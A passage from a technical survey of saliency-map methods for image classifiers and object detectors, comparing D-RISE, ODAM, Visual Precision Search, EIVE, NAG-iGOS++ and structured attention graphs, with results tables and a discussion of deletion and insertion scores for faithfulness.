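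In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) saw something similar when they ran iGOS++ on classifiers they had trained to recognise several kinds of object in one picture. The maps often marked small, important parts of an object. When the classifier was less certain, they contained artefacts that were hard to interpret.

Wrong predictions are harder to account for. If a user wants to know why the network did not recognise the correct class, the target score is usually low and the same argument applies. But a network can also be very confident in a wrong answer. The score then changes a lot along the path from the image to the baseline, so the developers' explanation does not cover this case. Perhaps mistakes often have no compact cause, as with the adversarial butterfly, so no small region can pass both tests.

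This limit matters because XAITK recommends iGOS++ to developers who want to find errors in their models and data. They usually begin with the images the classifier got wrong, where iGOS++ is least reliable. The X-ray case suggests beginning instead with confident, correct predictions. A network that relies on a shortcut often makes these on images from its own dataset, where the shortcut works. A developer can look for suspicious regions in those predictions, then edit the same regions in the misclassified images to check whether they explain the mistakes.

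Instead of searching for a mask, Stalder and colleagues train a second network to produce one for every class in a single pass. Training also applies both tests: the marked region must support the correct classes, and the rest of the image must leave the classifier as uncertain as possible. Because training uses the true labels, the second network learns to draw masks even for objects that the classifier misses. Such a mask may show where the object is rather than anything the classifier responded to. The method assumes that the classifier performs very well on its training data.

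With iGOS++, a user can at least detect many failures with only two more runs of the network, which give its score with the marked region removed and its score with that region alone. If the network is 95% confident in a wrong label but only 5% confident when given the marked region alone, that region does not contain enough evidence to explain the mistake.

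## Explaining one detection instead of one class

A classifier always returns a probability for "dog", however much of the image a mask covers, so the same score can be compared before and after masking. A detector returns a list of boxes that changes with the image. Suppose a detector finds a dog with a confidence of 0.9, and someone covers the dog's hind legs. The confidence of the candidate box that produced the original detection falls to 0.2, but that of a slightly shorter box rises to 0.85, and this box replaces the original. The hind legs seem almost essential if the target score is the confidence of the original candidate, but they hardly seem to matter if it is the highest confidence of any box on the dog. Class scores also don't measure the change in the box's size.

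How a detection is tracked as pixels are removed affects which saliency method appears to work best. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) tested maps in two ways as they removed pixels from an image. One test kept measuring the original candidate box, however its score changed. The other used only the detector's final output, after the usual post-processing, and counted the detection as lost unless a box of the same class overlapped the original with an IoU above 0.9. For the class scores of Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation ranked last of four methods on deletion in the first test and second in the other.

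### Why Grad-CAM highlights every object of the class

Gradient methods leave the image almost unchanged, so they can start from the class score of one detection without finding that detection again. But Grad-CAM's map does not show which object the score belongs to. Suppose the two cells in the earlier HiResCAM example each contain one person. The score of the left-hand detection depends only on the left cell, but Grad-CAM's map is [1, 1], which marks both people equally.

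This averaging flaw is a bigger problem in a detector. In a classifier, both people may well support the label "person", so a map that covers both can be accurate. *ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell) shows an example in which Grad-CAM, applied to a classifier, gives a single map for the breed in a photograph of two Labradors. A detector reports each dog separately, and a user may want to know why it found the one on the left.

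Petsiuk and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM on YOLOv3 highlights all objects of similar categories, because it amounts to displaying one feature map that holds the scores of many detections at once. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, measured the effect on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Of the Grad-CAM saliency that fell inside object boxes, 77% was in the boxes of objects other than the target.

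### D-RISE

D-RISE extends RISE, the method that averages random masks, to detectors. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues solve the problem of the changing list by searching each new list for the box that best matches the target:

1. Write the target detection as a vector $d_t$, with a box $L_t$, class probabilities $P_t$ and an objectness score of 1.
2. Draw 5,000 random masks, each from a 16 by 16 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible.
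3. Run the detector on each masked image and compute the similarity between the target and every box in the output.
4. Use the highest similarity as the weight $w_i$ of that mask.
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight: $H = \sum_i w_i M_i$.

The similarity between the target and a new detection $d_j$ is a product of three factors:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

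The first factor compares the boxes. The second is the cosine similarity of the two detections' class probabilities, which is 1 when the probabilities have the same proportions. The third is the objectness of the new detection, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors such as Faster R-CNN that don't provide it.

Suppose the target is a dog, with a probability of 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. In one masked image, the detector finds a box that overlaps the target with an IoU of 0.8, gives it probabilities of 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", and has an objectness of 0.9. The class similarity is $0.75/\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.95$, so the similarity is

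$$0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.684$$

A second dog nearby might have a class similarity of 1 and an objectness of 0.95, but an IoU of 0.1 with the target. Its overall similarity is 1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, which is lower than the first box's 0.684, so the mask's weight is 0.684. Pixels that tend to be visible when the weight is high are bright in the map.

A low value in any factor makes the product low. D-RISE therefore treats a detection as damaged if the box moves, the class changes or the objectness falls, and the finished map does not separate these effects. The class factor is also fairly insensitive. In the example, the probability of "dog" fell by a quarter, but the class similarity fell by only 5%.

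With a single class, the cosine is always 1, so the factor has no effect. This may explain why D-RISE did poorly on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds in which every object is a person. Zhao and Chan found that the brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the target's box for 1.5% of objects, compared with 82.6% on COCO, and they attribute this to the uninformative class probabilities. Overlapping neighbours probably add to the problem, because when a mask hides the target, a neighbour's box can be matched to it instead.

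D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be reused for every detection in an image, because only the similarities differ. On YOLOv3, D-RISE scored 0.562 on insertion, against 0.456 for the plain gradient and 0.405 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score was 0.044, barely better than the gradient's 0.046. The comparison somewhat favours D-RISE, because both scores were based on the similarity that D-RISE uses for its weights, while the gradient methods explained only a class probability.

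### Context outside the box

The ski poles and the tap mentioned earlier came from D-RISE maps. A single D-RISE map contains random speckles, so Petsiuk and colleagues also looked for patterns across many images. For each COCO category, they cropped the map around every detection, keeping some of the surroundings, then resized the crops to a common size and averaged them.

The average map for sinks was bright above the box. Petsiuk and colleagues realised only after seeing this that COCO's annotators had left taps out of the boxes for sinks, although a tap appears above most of them. The detector had learned to use the tap anyway. The upper body mattered most for people, while the saliency covered the whole animal for giraffes. The researchers also clustered the maps to look for anomalies like the watermark that others had found in an older dataset, but found none.

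These averages are good evidence that context affects detections, because D-RISE hid the tap at random in about half of its runs and the sink detections matched better when the tap was visible. They do not show that the tap is necessary, or whether it helps the detector recognise a sink or place the box around it.

When YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN gives the wrong class or a badly placed box, D-RISE can help explain the error by making one map for the prediction and another for the correct answer, then subtracting one from the other. In one example, the difference highlighted an umbrella's handle, which had caused the detector to extend the box. In another, a television's surroundings had led the detector to label it "microwave".

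### Explaining a missed object

D-RISE can also explain a missed object, because the target vector does not have to come from the detector. A person can write one using the object's true box, an objectness of 1, and a probability of 1 for the correct class. The similarity then measures how close the detector comes to producing that detection on each masked image.

Petsiuk and colleagues made a saliency map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that the detector responds to the relevant features in such cases and the failure comes later, for instance when non-maximum suppression discards the box. A map that highlighted no relevant region would suggest that the detector never learned the features.

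That diagnosis depends on the size of the similarity weights as well as the map. If a program rescales each map to the full range of colours, weights between 0.01 and 0.02 can produce as bright a picture as weights between 0.1 and 0.8, even though in the first case the detector barely responds to the straps. Looking at the candidate boxes before the clean-up would show directly whether one covered the backpack.

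Many detectors produce low-confidence candidates that never reach the final list of detections, and a gradient method can start from one of these to explain a missed object. Petsiuk and colleagues also state that gradient methods cannot explain a missed object because they have no output to start from, but this is true only of the final list. Later researchers compared gradient methods with D-RISE on missed objects by starting the gradients from such candidates, and the gradient methods did worse.

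### ODAM: one gradient for each cell

ODAM, the method of Zhao and Chan, keeps the speed of Grad-CAM but does not average the gradient over the whole grid. For any single output $Y$ of a detection, such as its class score, the map is

$$H = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \Phi\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\right)\odot A^k\right)$$

where $A^k$ is a feature map and $\Phi$ is a slight blur, whose width depends on the size of the detected object. Like HiResCAM, ODAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position; the blur and the ReLU are its additions. In the example with two people, this gives [2, 0] before blurring, so only the person on the left is bright. The blur reduces the noise of individual gradients but keeps their rough location.

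Zhao and Chan compared the methods on FCOS, a one-stage detector, using objects it had located accurately. The first two columns are percentages, and the last two give the share of saliency that fell on objects other than the target.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | On other objects, COCO | On other objects, CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 71.0% | 95.3% |
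| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 34.8% | 56.9% |
| ODAM, retrained detector | 74.45 | 46.66 | 34.1% | 51.3% |

ODAM clearly beats D-RISE on insertion, but its lead on deletion is negligible. Its main advantage is that it separates objects. Some of the remaining saliency on other objects is unavoidable because boxes overlap. When Zhao and Chan used exact object outlines instead, the share of ODAM's saliency on other objects in COCO fell to 19.5%, while D-RISE's was still 66.3%. People who had to identify the object a map explained were right 94% of the time with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM. One ODAM map took about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 3 minutes for D-RISE.

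For the last row of the table, Zhao and Chan retrained the detector with two added penalties, one for different maps for predictions of the same object and one for similar maps for different objects. The maps became slightly better separated, especially in crowds, but their deletion and insertion scores worsened. Zhao and Chan see a trade-off, because a map confined to one object leaves out any context that the detector uses. Retraining also changes the detector, so these maps explain a different model from the original.

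Non-maximum suppression often deletes a real person's box in a crowd because it overlaps heavily with someone else's. Zhao and Chan's version also compares the retrained detector's maps. It keeps an overlapping box if its map's correlation with the stronger detection's map is 0.2 or less, and removes a box with little overlap if the correlation exceeds 0.8. On CrowdHuman, this raised average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 87.8 to 89.3 for FCOS and from 86.9 to 88.1 for Faster R-CNN. The maps therefore contain information about which person a box belongs to that the box's position does not provide.

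### Separate maps for the class and the edges of the box

A detection consists of a class score and four coordinates, each with its own gradient. *DExT* and *ODSmoothGrad* therefore make five maps for every detection, one for the class and one for each of the left, top, right and bottom edges. ODAM can do the same. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class maps concentrated on the centre of the object, while the coordinate maps followed its extent.

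The maps for the edges depend on how the detector expresses a coordinate. In FCOS, each coordinate is the distance from a point inside the box to one edge, so a higher value always means a larger box. Because ODAM keeps only positive influences, its coordinate maps for FCOS show what pushes an edge outwards. If a detector instead gave the left edge as a position in the image, a higher value would move that edge to the right and make the box narrower, so the same formula would show what pushes it inwards.

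Gwon and Howell apply SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Because even slight noise can change the detections, they match boxes across 20 noisy copies wherever the IoU is at least 0.7, then average the maps of the matched boxes. If the detection disappears in a copy, there is no box to match, so the average presumably includes only the copies where the detection remains.

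To check the coordinate maps, they divided each object's outline into thirds and measured whether the map for the left edge lay mostly on the left third rather than the middle one, and did the same for the other edges. They report significant overlap with the expected parts for both RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN. This shows that the maps are plausible, meaning that they look sensible. A detector might locate the left edge of a partly hidden car using its right-hand wheel, in which case a faithful map would fail this check.

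Padmanabhan and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far the box moved. They made the maps with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, for three detectors. No method was best for both classes and boxes across all detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the maps for box coordinates had a sharp checkerboard pattern, and removing the pixels they marked affected the box too little for the maps to count as faithful.

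A saliency map can easily suggest an explanation that may be wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues examined a case in which EfficientDet, a one-stage detector, labelled a dog as a cat. The guided backpropagation map seemed to show a long tail that the dog did not have, and they concluded that the detector had falsely detected one. But guided backpropagation can partly reconstruct the input image, and the background contained stripes along the dog's body, so the map may have reproduced those stripes. Covering the stripes and checking whether the "cat" score fell would test their explanation.

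### Visual Precision Search and detectors that take text

Open-vocabulary detectors take an object's name or description as text, so they are not limited to a fixed list of classes. Grounding DINO combines text and image features at several stages. Florence-2 is a multimodal language model that generates object categories and coordinates as its answer. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for explaining detections from both models.

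Visual Precision Search is a greedy region search. It divides the image into 100 superpixels and ranks them with the objective $F$ described earlier, which rewards regions that are both sufficient and necessary. The new part is the target score:

$$G(S) = \max_i\; \text{IoU}(b_{\text{target}}, b_i)\cdot s_{c,i}$$

where $b_i$ is a box that the detector produces when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $s_{c,i}$ is its confidence in the target class. As in D-RISE, the best match represents the detection, but confidence replaces the cosine. The box in the dog example, with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.75, would score 0.6. The search considers even boxes with very low confidence. Otherwise most sets of one or two superpixels would score 0, and the search could not tell which was more promising.

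Chen and colleagues tested each half of the objective on COCO with Grounding DINO. The sufficiency term alone gave an insertion score of 0.537 and a deletion score of 0.080. The necessity term alone gave 0.363 and 0.038. The two terms together gave 0.546 and 0.038, so in this test a single ranking could do well on both measures.

To reduce the cost of the search, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, kept the same score and applied an early version of PhaseWin. Their results for correct detections by Grounding DINO on COCO were:

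| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Runs per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.3103 | 0.0519 | – |
| D-RISE | 0.4412 | 0.0402 | 5,000 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 regions | 0.5459 | 0.0375 | 10,100 |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 regions | 0.5195 | 0.0375 | 2,549 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 0.5141 | 0.0410 | 2,853 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 0.4785 | 0.0424 | 537 |

According to its abstract, PhaseWin achieves over 95% of the greedy search's faithfulness with 20% of the computation. On COCO, PhaseWin with 50 regions retained 92% of the greedy search's insertion score using 21% of its runs. For rare objects from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, it retained 90% using 18% of the runs. It retained more than 95% only on RefCOCO, where the detector has to find an object from a description, and there it used 28% of the runs. With 537 runs, PhaseWin still beat D-RISE on insertion, but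 not on deletion.

ODAM did much worse than D-RISE on Grounding DINO, although it did better on FCOS. Chen and colleagues blame the mixing of text and image features, which makes the gradient reflect both. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and they note elsewhere that ODAM's results depend on which layer supplies the feature maps. Florence-2 provides no confidence scores, so the search could use only box overlap for that model.

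Visual Precision Search also produces maps for objects that the detector missed or misclassified, with the true box and class as the target. Chen and colleagues counted how often Grounding DINO detected the object correctly when shown only the highest-ranked part of the image. On COCO, it did so for 41% of missed objects with Visual Precision Search, 27% with D-RISE and 14% with ODAM. For misclassified objects, the figures were 70%, 50% and 33%.

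These results suggest that something elsewhere in the image often interferes with a detection. In one example, a corkboard around an object seems to have kept the detector from finding it. However, the search tries thousands of altered images and keeps those that raise the score, so it may sometimes succeed because of an accidental effect of the masking. A stronger test would remove only the part suspected of interfering and fill the gap in several ways.

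Chen and colleagues also claim to prove that the greedy ranking is close to the best possible one, but the proof depends on diminishing returns, which Gu and colleagues later showed this kind of objective does not have. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured scores.

### EIVE: using the detector's own attention

The methods above need either a backward pass or many additional runs. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) makes maps for DETR and related detectors from values the network has already computed. These detectors start with a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and each query becomes one candidate detection. In every decoder layer, attention weights determine how much information a query takes from each position in the image, and EIVE turns these weights into a map.

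For a given target, it selects the query with the highest product of class probability and IoU in the last layer. It then collects that query's attention maps from all six layers and gives more weight to layers whose predictions match the target better. Finally, it computes the weighted arithmetic and geometric means of the maps, multiplies them and takes the square root.

The geometric mean suppresses positions that receive attention in only some layers. With two equally weighted layers, a position with attention values of 0.8 and 0.2 has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.4, which combine to 0.45. A position with values of 0.98 and 0.02 has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is 0.14 and the combined value is 0.26.

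None of this requires training. For COCO, Xiang and colleagues used detectors with publicly available, pretrained parameters. Their results for two of the five detectors they tested are below. Insertion and deletion here track the class score, and the time is per object and excludes the original detection.

| Method | Insertion, DETR | Deletion, DETR | Seconds, DETR | Insertion, Deformable DETR | Deletion, Deformable DETR | Seconds, Deformable DETR |
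|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 0.17 | 0.273 | 0.332 | 0.23 |
| D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 18.0 | 0.270 | 0.320 | 42.4 |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.238 | 0.796 | 63.0 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 110.9 |
| EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 0.04 | 0.387 | 0.321 | 0.08 |

EIVE's clearest advantage is its speed. Across the five detectors, it was about three to four times as fast as ODAM and hundreds of times as fast as D-RISE. It had the best class insertion score on three detectors but the best class deletion score on only one, the original DETR. When measured by box position instead of class score, EIVE had the best insertion result on all five.

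The comparison was somewhat uneven because Xiang and colleagues ran D-RISE with 2,000 masks instead of 5,000 and Visual Precision Search with 50 regions instead of 100, which makes both methods faster but probably lowers their scores. D-RISE can also reuse the same detector runs for every object in an image. The targets were true boxes, and the scores cover only objects the detector had found and classified correctly, so they provide no evidence about how well the methods explain misses or false alarms.

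Attention weights are also harder to interpret than a change in the output. A weight shows where a query collects information, but later layers may not use it. DETR's encoder mixes information from different parts of the image before the queries attend to it, so a weight at one position does not refer only to the pixels there. Insertion and deletion tests are therefore essential for attention maps.

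Xiang and colleagues did not report such tests for every part of the method. When they replaced a simple average of the layers with their combined formula on Deformable DETR, they reported only measures of location and compactness. The share of saliency inside the object's box rose from 75% to 92%, but some of the saliency the formula removes may have marked context that the detector used.

An optional addition does require training. It adds a penalty when a query attends to places far from its object, and leaves the rest of the training objective unchanged. With images at a fixed size of 800, Deformable DETR's mean average precision on COCO rose from 0.382 to 0.396, and the insertion score of its maps rose from 0.327 to 0.357. For another detector, DAB-DETR, accuracy hardly changed, but the insertion score rose from 0.176 to 0.224. Keeping a map close to its object therefore does not always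 make it less faithful, although Zhao and Chan's retraining had lowered the insertion score of their maps. But the penalty changes where the detector attends, so a map of the retrained detector may no longer reveal that the original relied on a tap or a pair of ski poles.

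## iGOS++ on detectors, and decisions with several explanations

The iGOS++ search needs a target score it can compute on every masked image, but masking changes a detector's list of boxes. *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2023) solves this by keeping the box fixed. Its version of the algorithm, NAG-iGOS++, also replaces the line search with a faster method and runs the search from several starting masks. Different starting masks can produce different maps of the same detection, and more than one of these maps can be correct.

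### A fixed box

For a two-stage detector, Jiang and colleagues keep the region proposal that produced the detection and, on each masked image, take the class score that the second stage gives that region. For a one-stage detector, they keep the anchor, which is the preset position and size from which the detector predicted the box. This class score replaces a classifier's probability in the iGOS++ objective.

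The map therefore explains why the detector gave a box the label "dog", but not why it put a box there. In the earlier example of a dog with its hind legs covered, the map would make the legs seem almost essential, although the detector would still find the dog.

Such a map can also fail to explain why a box is in the wrong place. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) shows a bicycle whose box was misplaced because of its rider. The paper's method, VX-CODE, adds patches to an empty image and runs the whole detector after each addition. Like D-RISE, it scores the result by both box overlap and class. It marked the rider's face and legs. A map made with a fixed box could show the rider only if the rider affected the label "bicycle".

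### A faster search

The line search in iGOS++ has to run the network again for every step length it tries. Nesterov's accelerated gradient uses a fixed step length $\alpha$ and adds momentum:

$$W_{k+1} = M_k - \alpha\,T(M_k)$$

$$M_{k+1} = W_{k+1} + \frac{k}{k+3}\,(W_{k+1} - W_k)$$

$M_k$ is the mask after $k$ iterations, and $T$ is the total gradient from the original algorithm. The first line is an ordinary step. The second moves the mask further in the direction that $W$ just changed. For example, if $W$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7 at some pixel when $k = 3$, the second line adds half of that change, −0.1, so the new mask value is 0.6.

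The search runs for at most five iterations. The detection example in the public iGOS++ code also uses five points on each path, so the four score terms take 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 forward and backward passes. Two other common optimisers, Adam and Nadam, were as fast as Nesterov's method but tended to leave scattered noise in the maps. At a resolution of 100 by 100, the insertion scores were 0.433 for Adam, 0.295 for Nadam and 0.548 for Nesterov's method.

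### Results on COCO

Jiang and colleagues tested the algorithm on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, and on a version of YOLOv3. The results for 16 by 16 masks were:

| Detector | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | D-RISE | 0.6422 | 0.6322 | 220 |
| Mask R-CNN | iGOS++ with line search | 0.5630 | 0.6692 | 146 |
| Mask R-CNN | NAG-iGOS++ | 0.5577 | 0.6760 | 62 |
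| Mask R-CNN | Best of four NAG-iGOS++ maps | 0.5388 | 0.6952 | 248 |
| YOLOv3 | D-RISE | 0.4985 | 0.4953 | 70 |
| YOLOv3 | iGOS++ with line search | 0.4804 | 0.4833 | 40 |
| YOLOv3 | NAG-iGOS++ | 0.4688 | 0.4922 | 14 |
| YOLOv3 | Best of four NAG-iGOS++ maps | 0.4015 | 0.5403 | 56 |

On Mask R-CNN, a single run of NAG-iGOS++ had better deletion and insertion scores than D-RISE and took less than a third of the time. On YOLOv3, it was five times as fast and had a better deletion score, but D-RISE had a slightly better insertion score. Nesterov's method mainly made iGOS++ faster, since the line search reached almost the same scores.

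The "best" variant runs the search from four starting masks and keeps the map with the largest difference between its insertion and deletion scores. The table reports these same scores, so some of the improvement comes from the selection itself. A user can make the same selection, because it requires only the image and the detector. But D-RISE is also random, and Jiang and colleagues did not run it four times and keep the best map. On Mask R-CNN, the "best" variant was also slower than D-RISE.

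The scoring also favours NAG-iGOS++ because it keeps the box fixed and uses a blurred baseline, as the search does. D-RISE chose its maps by a measure that includes the position of the box. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) multiplies the confidence in these tests by the overlap with the original box, because the usual curves don't account for where the object is. The comparison might have come out differently if its scoring had included this overlap.

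With a finer mask of 100 by 100 on Mask R-CNN, the deletion score of NAG-iGOS++ improved to 0.238, but its insertion score fell to 0.548. Adversarial masks are a possible cause, as with I-GOS, but comparisons between resolutions are less reliable.

### Several maps of one detection

Jiang and colleagues look for different maps by dividing the mask into a $K$ by $K$ grid and running the search once per cell, each time from a starting mask that singles out that cell. With $K = 2$ there are four searches. On photographs of an elephant and a truck, the maps marked different parts of the object. The detector's confidence stayed above 80% when any one of these regions was visible and the rest of the image was blurred.

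The iGOS++ objective favours marking both parts in the head-and-tail model, but a search of at most five steps may stop well short of the best mask. The deletion scores suggest that this happened, since confidence on Mask R-CNN still averaged about 0.56 as the marked pixels were removed. The individual maps are therefore better evidence that a region is sufficient than that it is necessary.

The regions can also overlap. All the Mask R-CNN maps of the truck included its centre, so the centre could be necessary even though no map sets it apart from the rest of the region. The YOLOv3 maps of the truck each included at least three corners of the box. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a one-stage detector may depend more on corners because the same network has to find both the class and the extent of the box, but one truck is weak evidence for a general difference.

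In another example, Mask R-CNN correctly placed a box around a person, but the map marked the head of one person and the feet of another. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector lacks a deep understanding of what a person is, but with the box fixed, the map shows only that this combination supports the label "person". A head and feet are both evidence of people, whether or not they belong to the same one. Running the whole detector on those parts alone would show whether it treats them as one body or returns two boxes.

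*You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) introduces YO-ReX, a tool that finds sufficient regions without gradients. It divides every detected box into parts, reveals combinations of parts in all the boxes at once, and subdivides the combinations that still produce the original labels. For images with ten objects, it ran YOLO 271 times on average, compared with 2,071 when the researchers explained each box separately.

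YO-ReX found that the upper curve of an apple, or just its top, was enough for the label "apple", and that in one photograph a foot was enough for "person". The tool returns only one region per object, and the choice depends on the order in which it tries the parts, so another order might have returned the person's face. It also searches only inside the box, assuming that the box contains everything the label requires, so it could not have found the tap that helped a detector recognise a sink.

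### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues had already studied how several regions of an image can each be sufficient for a classifier's decision. They count a region only if it passes their 90% rule and no smaller set of patches within it also passes. Their beam search starts with several single patches that score highly on a coarse saliency map. It tries adding up to 15 other patches to each, runs the network on every result, and keeps only the most promising sets for the next round.

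A structured attention graph displays the results. The program chooses three sufficient regions that share as few patches as possible and places them at the top. Below each one, it shows the region with one patch removed and the network's new confidence, and it continues removing patches down the graph until the confidence falls below 40%. Given any one of three different parts of a goldfinch photograph, the network predicted "goldfinch" with high confidence. Unlike a heatmap, the graph can show such alternatives, much as a logical formula can state that the network gives the label if patches A, B and C are visible, or if patches D and E are.

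The share of images with several sufficient regions depends on how the regions are searched for and defined. In one table, Shitole and colleagues report that 79% of images had only one region when regions could not overlap. When regions could share one patch, 59% had only one and 31% had two to five. In another table, the most common number of non-overlapping regions is two, which contradicts the 79%.

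Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reran the beam search on the classifier ResNet50 and compared it with their own tool, MultEX. Their tool reveals a small circle of the image at a random place, enlarges or moves the circle until the network gives the original label, and then removes unnecessary pixels. These are the shares of 3,923 ImageNet images with more than one non-overlapping region:

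| Search | Requirement | Images with several regions |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 90% of the original confidence | 30% |
| MultEX | 90% of the original confidence, and the same top class | 48% |
| MultEX | Same top class | 92% |

Looking for further regions can reveal errors that a single map would miss. In a photograph that ResNet50 classified as "racket", MultEX found two sufficient regions that included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third region contained only part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would not know that part of the shorts alone gave the model similar confidence.

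However, all three confidences are low. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses the related tool ReX, notes that nearly all such masked images are unlike the training data. A small patch may therefore receive a label on a blank background without contributing much to the decision on the full photograph. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports that no image in its medical datasets had several such regions, so they are not universal.

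### Hiding the marked region

A map can correctly mark a sufficient region and still mislead a user about what would happen if that region were hidden. For example, if a map marks only the head in the head-and-tail model, a user would expect hiding the head to lower the score, but the tail would keep it high.

Kelly and Chockler prove a general version of this point for monotonic classifiers, whose decision cannot be undone by revealing more of the image. In such a classifier, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one, because the decision stands as long as any sufficient region is fully visible. If an image has two sufficient regions that do not overlap, hiding only one of them never changes the decision. Real networks are not always monotonic, as the earlier ladybird example showed, so the rule can fail for them.

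The effect of hiding only part of a region varies between networks. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, the Oregon State group removed patches from sufficient regions and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original confidence:

| Network | Sufficient regions per image | Patches per region | Smaller sets |
|---|---|---|---|
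| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

Swin-T, a transformer, usually loses confidence gradually as patches disappear, which the group calls compositional behaviour. ResNet50, an older convolutional network, is more disjunctive. Its confidence falls quickly when a region is partly hidden, but another region may be enough for the same label. Larger regions have more subsets, which raises Swin-T's count of these sets, but ConvNeXt-T has smaller regions than ResNet50 and still has 18 times as many sets. The main cause seems to be normalisation, the way a network rescales its internal values. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation in a variant of Swin-T reduced the count from 4,276 to 943.

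Shitole and colleagues tested whether people can predict how hiding parts of an image affects a classifier. They showed 60 students ten photographs, each with two partly hidden versions, and asked which version the classifier would give the original label with more confidence. Students with a structured attention graph answered 8.6 of the ten questions correctly on average. Those with an I-GOS map averaged 5.4 and those with a Grad-CAM map 5.3, while guessing would average 5. Students with either kind of heatmap were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

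The graphs had an advantage in this test because they displayed the network's confidence for combinations of patches similar to those in the questions, and students could click on an answer to highlight the relevant ones. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the task also used images with several sufficient regions, where a single map is least informative. The graphs took about 70% longer to use. Despite the graphs' advantages in the test, the heatmap results are a reason not to rely on one map to predict what a model will do when an object is partly covered. If the score stays high after the marked region is hidden, one can search the rest of the image for another region that supports the same decision.

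## Scoring faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels

Most comparisons between methods so far use two numbers, the deletion score and the insertion score. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed them in this form together with RISE, so that a program could check a map against the model without a person deciding where the evidence should be.

To compute the deletion score, the program sorts the pixels from brightest to dimmest on the map, replaces them with the baseline in batches, and runs the model after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of the target score against the share of pixels removed. A low area means the target score dropped early, as it should if the map ranks necessary pixels first. For the insertion score, the program starts from the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is better.

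Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9, which falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the pixels disappear. Straight lines between the five points divide the area into four strips. Each strip is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the scores at its two ends:

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9+0.4}{2}+\frac{0.4+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0}{2}\right) = 0.2875$$

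A map that ranked the background first might produce scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with an area of 0.6625. Some researchers instead average the scores after each removal, which would give 0.175 for the first map. The two formulas agree when the steps are small but can differ considerably when there are a few large steps.

Both scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. In the head-and-tail model, a gradient map gives the head 1 and the tail 0, while RISE gives them 0.9 and 0.85. If the image contains nothing else, the two maps get the same deletion score because the head is deleted first in both cases. Neither score measures whether the tail should be blank or almost as bright as the head.

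Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each score. For insertion, they added pixels to a blurred image, because restoring an oval region on a plain canvas creates sharp edges that may lead the classifier to label it a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps do better at insertion, where secondary evidence keeps raising the score. It prefers deletion because the first altered images are close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an image that looks nothing like the original. The Oregon State group prefers insertion because it is wary of adversarial masks. Both concerns are justified, so it makes sense to report both scores.

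### The pointing game

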